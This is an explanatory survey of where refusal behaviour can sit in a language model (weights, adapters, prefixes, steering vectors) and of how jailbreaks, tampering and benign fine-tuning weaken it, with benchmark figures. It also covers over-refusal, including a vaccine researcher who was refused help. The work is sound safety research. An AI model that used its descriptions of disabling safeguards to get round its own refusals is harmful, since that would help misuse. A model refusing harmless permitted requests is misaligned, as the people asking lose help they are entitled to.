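# Where safety behaviour can live in a language model: weights, adapters, learned prefixes and inference-time interventions compared

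## Language models, safety behaviour and the places it can be stored

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, computing at each step how likely every possible next piece is. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their developers want them to answer most requests but refuse some, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. The basic design of a language model doesn't make it refuse anything, so someone has to add that behaviour. It can be added in the numbers that define the model, in a small module attached to it, in a block of extra vectors placed before the user's text, or in an adjustment to the model's internal state while it runs. The choice affects who can remove the behaviour, what resources it requires and what else changes along with it.

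Safety behaviour mostly means refusing a harmful request or redirecting it towards something harmless, but it also includes producing less toxic or biased text. Most of the measured evidence concerns refusal, which limits how far the findings generalise. In *TAMPERBENCH*, for example, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 models but studied only safeguards that work by refusal, not those that keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Guardrails, which are separate programs that check a model's inputs or outputs, are a different kind of protection.

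Developers train a model in stages. Pretraining is the long first stage, on a large text corpus. Post-training covers the shorter later stages, which teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse. All of these stages adjust the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it. The weights then stay fixed while the model answers, but its activations, the vectors it computes from a particular input, differ from one request to the next.

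### One request through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Suppose a user asks one to write an email that tricks a coworker into revealing her password. The software first splits the request into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then looks up each token's row in a large table called the embedding matrix. Each row is a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

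This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update compactly:

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

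Here $h_{\ell}$ is the token's vector after layer $\ell$, and the two $\Delta$ terms are what the blocks add. The residual-stream picture comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which points out that the stream does no processing of its own. Layers use it to pass results to one another, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

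Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the block multiplies the residual vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the token's query with the keys of that token and of every token before it. The better the match, the more of the earlier token's value it copies across. In the notation that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use with small variations:

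$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

The softmax function turns the match scores into positive shares that add up to 1, $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is a weight matrix that brings the result back to the size of the residual stream. Each layer runs many of these units, called heads, in parallel and adds up their outputs. In the example, a head might carry information from "tricks" to "password", so that the vector at "password" reflects a deception rather than, say, a forgotten login. The sum runs only over $j \le i$, so a token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens. Every later token can therefore use information from the very front of the input.

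The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final token's vector into one score for each entry in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{LN}(h_L))$$

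LN is a rescaling step and $L$ is the number of layers. The software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

For the password request, the first token drawn might be either "Subject", which would begin the email, or "I", which would begin an apology. A refusal is a run of high-probability tokens, generated in the same way as any other output, so any method that makes the model safer has to shift those probabilities by changing something earlier in the calculation. Since the software usually draws tokens at random from the distribution, a model that almost always refuses a request may still answer it occasionally.

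### What the request meets in each of the four places

The most familiar method is to train safety behaviour into the weights, which adds no separate safety component that could be found or removed. The password request then goes through the same sequence of operations as before, but with different numbers in the matrices, so the vectors differ from the first changed layer onwards.

An adapter is a small trained module that sits beside some of the model's original matrices and adds its output to theirs, leaving the matrices unchanged. The most common kind is LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues developed at Microsoft and described in *LoRA* (2021). For the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, their module took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model. An operator can keep the module separate and swap it for another, or add it permanently into the weights, after which the model processes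 requests with the changed weights.

A learned prefix leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts trained vectors before the request, where every token of the request can attend to them. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) describes prompt tuning, which places the vectors at the embedding layer, where the vectors of ordinary words would be. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) supplies them directly as keys and values in every layer. Li and Liang trained only about 0.1% as many parameters as the model contains. They called the vectors "virtual tokens" because the vectors act like text but correspond to no real words.

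To apply a steering vector, the serving software adds a fixed vector to the model's activations at a chosen layer, and the remaining layers compute from the shifted values. This leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts no prefix before the request. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, divide the method into three steps: choose a concept, compute a direction that captures it (often by subtracting the activations for one set of prompts from those for a contrasting set), and add that direction during generation.

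Ostermann and colleagues picture a model's behaviour as a path across a landscape. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) reshapes the landscape, prompting moves the starting point, and steering deflects the path. A learned prefix looks most like prompting, though they class it with adapters because both require training. *Why Steering Works* (2026) gives a more unified account, describing fine-tuning, LoRA and steering all as changes to a layer's weights or to its bias, a constant that the layer adds.

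Ostermann and colleagues rate adapters, prefixes and steering as easy to reverse and full fine-tuning as hard to reverse, and they count reversibility as an advantage. It is one for someone adjusting a model's tone, but in a safeguard it is also a weakness, because whoever can switch the component on can usually switch it off.

### Four levels of access

How much that matters depends on who can turn the safeguard off. Researchers commonly sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines a black-box evaluator as one who can send queries and see outputs. A grey-box evaluator also gets a limited view of internals such as activations, and a white-box evaluator has full access, including the ability to fine-tune. But *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box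 Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for a company that deploys someone else's model. Such a company has the logs, the system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's text) and the configuration, but cannot see the internals. Both schemes suit investigators, whose concern is what they can see. For a safeguard, it is more useful to classify access by what a person can change, which gives four levels.

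The first is someone who can only send text. This person can rephrase a request or repeat it many times, but every stored component stays active.

The second is a customer who can fine-tune a model through its provider. As OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes, the customer uploads examples and the provider runs the training, so the customer changes the model's behaviour without holding the weights. The provider can screen the examples, but Hossain and colleagues cite work in which researchers designed training data to get past such screening. They also cite evidence that benign fine-tuning, meaning further training on harmless data for an ordinary purpose, can unintentionally weaken refusals. OpenAI is phasing out this level of access, according to its *Deprecations* page. It closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new users on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will be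 unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

The third is the operator, who runs the serving software and decides which adapter to load, whether to put a prefix in front of each request and whether to add a steering vector. The operator can remove any of these safeguards by changing the configuration, without training the model or knowing how to attack it.

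The fourth level includes anyone who holds the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download, so anyone can hold them. A holder can do everything people at the other three levels can, and can also retrain the model without oversight or edit its internal representations directly. Hossain and colleagues use "tampering" to mean changes to a model's weights or internal representations that can undermine its safeguards. Neither of the middle two levels necessarily includes the other's abilities. A fine-tuning customer may be unable to switch off the provider's prefix, and a company that configures a hosted model may be unable to train it.

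### How researchers score safety

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer, so a lower rate is safer. The definition does not specify how many tries each request gets or who decides whether an answer is harmful, and both choices can change the result greatly.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts that get a model to answer something it would otherwise refuse. They used 50 harmful requests on three small open-weight models and scored the results in three ways. The crudest was keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Another used a judge model, a second language model that grades the response against written criteria. For attacks that translate the request into a less widely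 used language, keyword matching gave an attack success rate of 96.0% and the judge gave 2.7%. When the researchers examined one model's final responses, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or giving any help.

Repeated attempts also make a success more likely. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. At $p = 0.01$, that chance is about 60% after 90 attempts. In the main benchmark, Llama 2 had an ASR of zero on the plain requests under all three scoring methods. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each of the same requests, with no jailbreak, the judge marked at least one response as a success for half of the requests. Some of these may be judging errors, which become more likely when 100 responses are scored, but a single refusal is still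 weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

The criteria for that judge came from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, whose scoring method is now common. StrongREJECT consists of 313 forbidden prompts and a judge that answers three questions about each response: whether it refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The last two start as ratings from 1 to 5, which the method rescales to run from 0 to 1. The score is then

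$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores 0, and so does a rambling answer of no use to anyone. A detailed and credible answer scores 1. An average StrongREJECT score is not an ASR, though people sometimes read it as one: an average of 0.5 could mean full answers to half the requests or half-useful answers to all of them.

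Souly and colleagues checked their StrongREJECT judge against people, who rated 1,361 responses on the same scale. On average, the judge scored responses 0.01 higher than the human raters did, while string matching, their version of the keyword test, scored them 0.48 higher. String matching's ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT's. Nguyen and colleagues gave the same criteria to a different model, which this validation doesn't cover, and they note that its accuracy remains unproven.

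Crude measures overstate harm so much partly because jailbreaks tend to make models less capable. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained away its refusals, so any drop in its score had to come from lost ability. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to lower both the quality of Dolphin's answers and the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o on ordinary exam questions.

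Ability therefore affects every safety score, so researchers also report utility, a model's performance on ordinary tasks. Hossain and colleagues measure it with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. When they tuned an attack on Qwen3-8B only to raise the model's StrongREJECT score, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%. The model scored as dangerous but had lost much of the ability that would make it so. Their main results therefore count only attacks that leave a model with at least 90% of its original accuracy.

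The other example is a defence called TAR, a training method meant to make refusals survive tampering. It lowered the worst harmfulness score of a Llama 3 model by 0.12. But before any attack, the defended model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against 0.45 for the undefended one. Some of that gap came from ignoring the requested answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. TAR would look like a partial success from the safety score alone.

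Utility benchmarks can still miss over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A model that refused everything would have a perfect ASR of zero but would score badly on these benchmarks. However, a model that refuses only alarming-sounding requests could keep its full accuracy, because benchmark questions seldom sound alarming, and still turn away a pharmacist who asks which dose of a painkiller is dangerous. Detecting this requires a separate set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

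## What it means for safety to be intrinsic to a model

Researchers often call safety "intrinsic" to distinguish it from an outside safeguard, but they draw the line in different places. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) counts anything that shapes what a model is disposed to do as intrinsic, including classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Most other papers treat those classifiers as the standard example of an external safeguard. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for AI agents, uses the word for failures that happen when nobody is attacking. Three other meanings matter more for comparing where safety behaviour can be stored: location, persistence and understanding.

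### Location, persistence and understanding

Safety is intrinsic by location if it comes from the model itself rather than from a separate filter, as when a model refuses because of its weights. Adapters, prefixes and steering vectors are harder to classify because "the model" can mean either the weight file or everything the operator runs.

Persistence is how well the behaviour survives later training. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "native safety" to mean safety that a model acquires in pretraining and keeps through later fine-tuning.

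Understanding means that a model can tell whether an answer is safe, and why, rather than merely imitating refusals. Researchers measure this with an ordinary classification task. They show the model a request and an answer, ask whether the answer is safe, and compare the model's judgement with a label from another source.

A model can have one of these without the others. In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied three small reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. One had 7 billion weights and gave harmful answers to 50.2% of StrongREJECT's plain requests. After STAR-1, a method that trains on curated safe answers, the rate was 2.9%, and this safer behaviour is in the weights. But the training also made the model worse at telling safe answers from unsafe ones. When the researchers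 asked it to classify answers, its F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) fell from 48.4 to 32.2, while random guessing scored 62.4. A low F1 can come from seldom using one of the two labels, so the model was not necessarily wrong most of the time.

A model can also classify answers better than guessing would and still comply with harmful requests. Before any extra safety training, the 14-billion-weight model scored 71.1 on classification, compared with 60.4 for guessing, but complied with 41.2% of the harmful requests. Persistence can fail separately. Shang and colleagues found that later fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate of a model with ordinary safety post-training by 11.58 percentage points.

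### Training the model's own judgement

Zhang and colleagues tried to produce understanding directly. Their method, SInternal, never shows the model a refusal to copy. The model first writes eight responses to each of several thousand prompts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then reviews responses against written safety rules, giving a critique and a verdict. For harmful prompts the researchers kept only those that had drawn both safe and unsafe responses, and took one of each. They trained the model on about 6,000 of these reviews, so it learned only to assess its own answers. The results for the 14-billion-weight model were:

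| Measure | Original model | STAR-1 | SInternal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, plain harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 41.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| ASR, disguised requests (Fortress) | 52.6% | 28.2% | 19.2% |
| ASR, disguised requests (WildJailbreak) | 44.4% | 18.4% | 6.8% |
| ASR, attacks on the written reasoning (HCoT) | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Harmless requests answered in full (XSTest) | 95.6% | 94.0% | 98.0% |
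| F1 at classifying answers | 71.1 | 53.9 | 89.3 |

The last row probably overstates the gain. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training reviews and also labelled this test, so part of the score reflects agreement with that model. A different model graded the attacks, which makes those rows more independent. Fortress is a better test of generalisation than WildJailbreak, because 2,000 of the training prompts came from WildJailbreak.

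Training a model to review answers seems to make its own answers safer partly by making it check them more often. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o search the models' written reasoning under attack for any check on the safety of the planned response. It found one in 16.0% of cases for the original model, 28.4% for the STAR-1 version and 50.4% for the SInternal version. In all three versions, responses were almost always safe when a check appeared. More frequent checks can't be the whole explanation, because 78.8% of SInternal's responses were safe and only about 50 of those percentage points came with a visible check. The critiques used in training were also important. When the researchers trained on verdicts without them, the attack success rate on Fortress rose from 19.2% to 46.8%, not far below the original model's.

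SInternal also provided a better starting point for reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses instead of supplying examples. After reinforcement learning from that starting point, HCoT attacks on the 14-billion-weight model succeeded 62% of the time, which is still a serious problem but lower than the 92% to 98% from other starting points.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, use a signal from the model itself and no outside judge. They noticed that safety-trained models are more confident when they refuse than when a jailbreak gets a harmful answer out of them. They measure confidence by the average entropy of a response $o$ to a request $q$:

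$$\bar H(o \mid q) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} P(v \mid q, o_{<t})\,\log P(v \mid q, o_{<t})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the response and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability. In Llama 3.1 8B it averaged 0.477 for safe responses and 1.161 for harmful ones, and safe responses had lower average entropy in all four models tested.

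The resulting method, SIRL, uses $-\bar H$ as the reward. The model produces several responses to each of 15,000 unlabelled prompts, and training makes the more confident ones more likely while limiting drift from the original model. SIRL raised the share of jailbreak attempts that Llama 3.1 8B resisted from 84.3% to 99.1%, averaged over 20 attack methods. Random rewards gave 85.2%, and rewarding high entropy lowered the share to 72.1%. Results were weaker against an attack that adapts to the particular model, with two Qwen models resisting 71% to 89% of attempts.

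This reward does not refer to harm. It works, as Shen and colleagues explain, because earlier safety training repeated refusals until the model gave them confidently. SIRL therefore strengthens a habit the model already has, and in a model trained to comply confidently, the same reward would presumably strengthen compliance. With continued training, the model also began to refuse some harmless questions. The word "understanding" fits SInternal better, since it trains and tests the model's ability to assess answers. Neither set of benchmarks includes benign fine-tuning, so neither method's effects have been shown to persist.

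### Filters, harnesses and probes

The usual external alternative is a guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which reads the request before the main model does and the reply before the user does. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that developers can update such a classifier easily without changing the main model, but that it covers only the categories and examples in its training data and tends to miss subtle or multilingual harm. A separate component also still works when the main model fails. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) makes this the main argument for external safeguards, because if a robot's only protection is inside the model that plans its actions, nothing can stop a bad plan from reaching the motors.

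Guard models take time, because each step has to wait for the one before. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, write the delay as

$$L = T_{\text{input filter}} + T_{\text{model}} + T_{\text{output filter}} + 2\,T_{\text{network}}$$

and cite measurements of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for the guard models alone. Their larger complaint is that a guard model sees only text. If a request looks innocent but pushes the main model's activations towards a harmful answer, the filter has no access to that evidence.

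Most companies that deploy a model can't retrain it, so they build a harness of prompts, rules and code around it. Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, tested one at Intel that checks requests against text patterns, adds safety instructions, marks outside documents as untrusted data and screens some replies. Across six models, the share of attacks that succeeded fell clearly for only the two weakest models, from 12.9% to 7.1% and from 10.2% to 3.6%. These were two significant results among eighteen comparisons, with one run each, so they are suggestive at best. The text patterns contributed little. They flagged 38.7% of attacks, but only 0.4% after trivial changes to the text. An external layer can also make a model less safe. This harness told the model when it had found no sign of harm, and on disguised attacks that reassurance raised the share of harmful tasks completed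 by Claude Haiku 5.5 from 0% to 16%.

A probe is harder to classify. It is a small classifier that reads the model's activations and flags harmful content. Khatri and colleagues trained one with 12.6 million weights on the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, leaving the model unchanged. It reached F1 scores of 82.7 and 83.5 on two datasets, in the same range as guard models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and ran in under a millisecond alongside generation. It also scored 99.1 on the plain requests in WildJailbreak, but the researchers left out the disguised ones, so that figure isn't evidence about jailbreaks.

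*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) calls its activation probe an "intrinsic guardrail". The label fits the probe's input, because it reads activations inside the model, which a guard model can't do. But the probe only produces a warning, and separate software has to stop the output. If an operator removes that software, the model answers exactly as it would without the probe. For the question of who can remove the safeguard, this reliance on external software matters more than the probe's access to activations.

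### Can safety be a property of a model at all?

This comparison assumes that a model can be safe or unsafe in itself. *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, denies this for most misuse. Its main example is phishing. A phishing email may just tell someone about an urgent deadline and ask them to open a link, as many ordinary work emails do. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model could therefore refuse all phishing emails only if it refused to write emails at all.

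Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the same holds for biology, where most questions that would help a weapon-maker are general laboratory questions, and for disinformation, which can consist of accurate summaries placed in a misleading setting. Even a model that could not be jailbroken would lack the facts it needed to apply its rules, because a malicious user can leave those facts out. The two see some use in refusal training but conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, for example in email scanners and in monitoring of an account's whole history.

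Traditional safety engineering gives them some support. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that the same humanoid robot poses different risks in a care home and in a factory. Car-industry standards do let engineers assess a component apart from its use, but McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult even for an electric motor, because someone has to analyse every way a manufacturer might install it. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

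In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) accepts many of the points but rejects the blanket conclusion. He argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that choosing between them takes case-by-case judgement.

In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a researcher describes wanting to use the genetic diversity of Lassa virus strains in Nigeria to guide vaccine design. ChatGPT and Claude restricted their help, while DeepSeek gave much more. Whether a model should help in this case depends on who is asking and what they will do next, because someone with a hostile purpose could ask similar questions. Users can lie about their purpose, so Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes giving sensitive answers only to users whose institution or identity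 the provider has verified. That information has to come from outside the model, so here Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

Context hardly matters for sexual images of children because no purpose makes them acceptable, so a model can refuse to generate them without knowing anything about the user. Narayanan and Kapoor list this as an exception, which brings them closer to O'Keefe than the two titles suggest. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as well, but withdrew that example because a model can't know whether the person shown has consented. They still think refusing to generate any nudes is worth the loss of harmless ones. This suggests a better criterion than either title does. Refusal by the model works where people can accept losing the whole category of output, including harmless cases, as they can with nude images but not with emails.

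The dispute is also mainly about misuse, and O'Keefe's position is stronger for an agent's own mistakes. In AgentCanary's tests without an attacker, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 81.0 out of 100 for avoiding harmful actions. The model didn't need to know whether a user had a malicious purpose in these tests, so behaving better would have helped directly.

### Removing the hazard or adding a barrier

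The word "intrinsic" blurs an older engineering distinction between avoiding a hazard and controlling it. In the 1970s, the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued that plants should choose avoidance, with the motto "What you don't have, can't leak" (quoted in Ellis, *Making Facilities Safer by Design*). Murphy and Ackroyd's *Flixborough 50 Years On* applies the idea to the 1974 explosion at an English chemical plant. A poorly engineered bypass caused the release, but the consequences would have been much less severe if the plant had held less flammable material.

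Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, sorts protections into four kinds and illustrates them with a lawn mower. Inherent measures remove the hazard, such as by replacing the blade with a string trimmer. Passive measures, such as the deck over the blade, work just by being there. Active measures detect a dangerous condition and respond, like the switch that disengages the blade when the user lets go of the handle. Procedural measures, such as telling people to wear steel-toed shoes, depend on what people do. Inherent measures are usually the most reliable, followed by passive, active and procedural ones.

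For misuse of a language model, the hazard is the model's ability to produce a harmful answer. Training the model to refuse doesn't remove that ability. *The Open-Weight Problem* observes that the knowledge stays in the weights, and anyone who has them can get at it by stripping out the refusals. Trained refusal is closest to an active measure, because it responds to a harmful request by diverting the output. It is intrinsic in the sense that it is located in the model, but it isn't inherently safe. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) similarly says that repairing an opaque model after the fact doesn't count as inherently safe design.

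Adapters and learned prefixes that produce refusals are active measures of the same kind, but they are easier to detach. A steering vector that the operator applies to every input is more like the mower's deck because it doesn't have to detect anything, but this also means it makes the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. If the software applies the vector only when a classifier flags a request, the vector becomes an active measure. Guard models are also active measures, and identity checks are procedural ones.

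Only the weights can be inherently safer in Hendershot's sense, and only if the model never learned the dangerous material or has truly lost it. Native safety does not guarantee this, since a model can learn how a topic works during pretraining while also learning to refuse it. Hendershot also warns that a design is inherently safer only against a particular hazard. A model that knew no virology could not help anyone make a virus more dangerous, but it would be useless to the Lassa researcher and could still write phishing emails.

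### Three practical tests

Since "intrinsic" has so many meanings, it is more useful to ask what happens to a safety behaviour in practice.

One test of whether safety is intrinsic to a model is to copy only the weight file to another machine, run it without the original prompts, prefixes or steering code, and measure the attack success rate (ASR) again. Behaviour trained into the weights remains. An adapter's contribution remains only if someone has merged it into the weights. The effect of a prefix, guard model, harness or probe is lost, as is that of a steering vector unless someone has written it into the weight file as a constant that a layer adds.

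Another is whether the behaviour survives benign fine-tuning. Shang and colleagues measure this as

$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \text{ASR}_{\text{after}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{before}}$$

with training on harmless material, such as school mathematics problems, in between. The change needs reading together with the starting value, because a model that was already unsafe may show no increase at all.

The remaining test is whether the behaviour resists being switched off. Resistance is a matter of degree, best described by the least access someone needs to disable the safeguard and the effort it takes. Someone with an operator's access can remove a prefix or a steering vector, but disabling a refusal trained into the weights requires fine-tuning access or the weights themselves.

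## What weights, adapters, prefixes and steering vectors can each change

A safeguard can fail even if nobody tries to remove it, because the mechanism that implements it can't express the rule its designers wanted. For refusal, that rule is usually to refuse harmful requests and answer the rest, so the safeguard's effect has to depend on the input. A steering vector applied to every input shifts the activations in the same way for all of them at the layer where it acts. A learned prefix can affect some inputs more than others, but only by competing with the user's text for attention. The effect of a weight change can depend on the input in more varied ways, and an adapter is a restricted form of weight change.

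### One equation for weights, adapters and steering vectors

Most of a transformer's weights belong to linear layers. A linear layer multiplies a vector $h$ by a matrix $W$ and adds its bias $b$. *Why Steering Works* writes fine-tuning, LoRA and steering as versions of one change to such a layer:

$$h' = (W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,h + (b + m_2\,\Delta b)$$

The numbers $m_1$ and $m_2$ set the strength of the change. Subtracting the layer's original output, $Wh + b$, leaves what the intervention adds:

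$$\Delta h = m_1\,\Delta W\,h + m_2\,\Delta b$$

The matrix $\Delta W$ multiplies $h$, so its effect varies with the request. The vector $\Delta b$ has the same effect on every request.

Full fine-tuning can change both $W$ and $b$, with no restriction on $\Delta W$. LoRA normally leaves $b$ unchanged and requires $\Delta W = BA$, where $A$ has only $r$ rows, $B$ has only $r$ columns, and $r is the adapter's rank. With a rank of 8, $A$ reduces the incoming vector to eight numbers, which set how far $B$ moves the output along each of eight directions. A steering vector changes only $b$.

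What a change can do also depends on where in the layer it acts. A feed-forward block computes a function $F(x)$ of the residual stream $x$ and adds it back, giving $x + F(x)$. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of altering this sum. Training the block's last matrix changes $F(x)$ but not $x$. The paper's form of steering acts on the sum, so it changes $x$ and $F(x)$ together. In a one-dimensional example, the weight change can produce $x + \alpha F(x)$ and the steering can produce $\beta(x + F(x))$, but scaling $x$ and $F(x)$ independently requires both methods. Training both together raised accuracy by up to 3.8% over the better method alone. However, this "steering" is a small trained function of the activations, so it is closer to an adapter than to a fixed steering vector.

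### A two-coordinate example

Suppose a model's internal state has two coordinates, one for how harmful the request looks and one for how strongly the model leans towards refusing. A harmful request produces the state $(1, 0)$ and a harmless one produces $(0, 0)$. The model refuses when the refusal coordinate is close to 1, so it currently answers both. For simplicity, assume the layer passes its input through unchanged.

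Adding a steering vector of $(0, 1)$ moves the harmful request to $(1, 1)$ and the harmless one to $(0, 1)$, so the model now refuses both. No choice of strength would separate them on the refusal coordinate, because the vector shifts both by the same amount.

A rank-one adapter can separate them. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad BA = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

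Here $A$ reads the harm coordinate and $B$ writes the result to the refusal coordinate. The harmful request becomes $(1, 1)$ and the harmless one stays at $(0, 0)$. If the model should also respond differently to another kind of request, for example by asking a clarifying question, the adapter needs a second measurement and a second output direction, so its rank must be at least two.

The adapter's selectivity depends on the harm coordinate being accurate. If a disguised harmful request has coordinates $(0.2, 0)$, the adapter moves it only to $(0.2, 0.2)$ and the model answers. The steering vector moves it to $(0.2, 1)$ and the model refuses, but in this example the steering vector also makes the model refuse every other request, including harmless ones.

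In a real model, later layers can make a constant vector selective. Suppose a later layer triggers a refusal only when the two coordinates add up to more than 1.5. After steering, the harmful request adds up to 2 and the harmless one to 1, so the model refuses only the harmful one. The later layer does the selecting, because the vector only moves harmful requests over a threshold that layer already had. If the two requests had identical activations at the steered layer, they would stay identical after adding the vector or applying an adapter there. To tell them apart, the model would need a change in an earlier layer, before the difference between them disappeared.

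### How a prefix changes attention

A prefix does not fit the equation above, because it adds something for the attention heads to read and leaves $W$ and $b$ alone. Consider one head, one token of the user's request and a prefix of one vector. Let $s_j$ be the match score between that token's query and the key of token $j$. Without the prefix, token $j$ gets the share $e^{s_j}/Z$ of the attention, where $Z$ is the sum of all the $e^{s_j}$. The prefix has a key of its own, with score $s_p$, and takes the share

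$$a = \frac{e^{s_p}}{e^{s_p} + Z}$$

Every other share shrinks by the factor $1 - a$. If $o$ is the head's original output and $v$ is the prefix's value vector, the new output is

$$o' = (1 - a)\,o + a\,v$$

The vector $v$ is the same for every request, but $a$ depends on the token's query and on the rest of the text. A prefix therefore pushes in a fixed direction by a variable amount, which makes it more flexible than a steering vector.

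In the two-coordinate example, let $v = (0, 1)$ and suppose that $a$ is 0.5 for the harmful request and 0.1 for the harmless one. The harmful request becomes $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the harmless one $(0, 0.1)$. A model that refuses when the second coordinate is above 0.3 would refuse the harmful request and answer the harmless one. Doubling the value vector to $(0, 2)$ would raise the second coordinates to 1 and 0.2, but their ratio would remain five to one because it depends only on the attention shares. The harmful request's first coordinate also falls from 1 to 0.5, since attention to the prefix reduces attention to the request. In a real transformer this loss is only partial, because the block adds its output to the residual stream, which retains the output of earlier layers.

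In 2023, Petrov, Torr and Bibi drew a stricter conclusion from this derivation in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*. A prefix shrinks every other share by the same factor, so it can't change their ratios. Suppose that in the request for a deceptive email, a head at "password" attends to "tricks" three times as strongly as to "email". If the layer receives the same vectors, that ratio will stay three to one under any prefix. Fine-tuning can change the ratio because it can alter the matrices that produce queries and keys, and so can LoRA when applied to those matrices.

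A longer prefix adds one term to the formula for each vector, so in principle it can push in many directions. But in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, attention was spread over the prefix vectors in nearly the same way for every input, so the combined push hardly changed direction. They suspect that this is because a single vector in their set-up has to produce both the key that attracts attention and the value that sets the direction, and these two roles conflict. Training the keys and values separately, as some versions of prefix tuning do, should remove that conflict.

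The limits also apply to ordinary text prompts and to prompt tuning. Any text prompt is a possible choice of learned embeddings, and any set of learned embeddings produces keys and values that a prefix could supply directly. The reverse isn't true, so prefix tuning is the most flexible of the three. Li and Liang found that performance dropped significantly when they trained vectors only at the embedding layer.

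### How much the limits of a prefix matter

Petrov and colleagues demonstrated the limit on a small transformer trained to sort numbers in ascending order. Full fine-tuning made it sort in descending order, but a prefix couldn't, because the model's one attention head still attended to the smallest numbers first.

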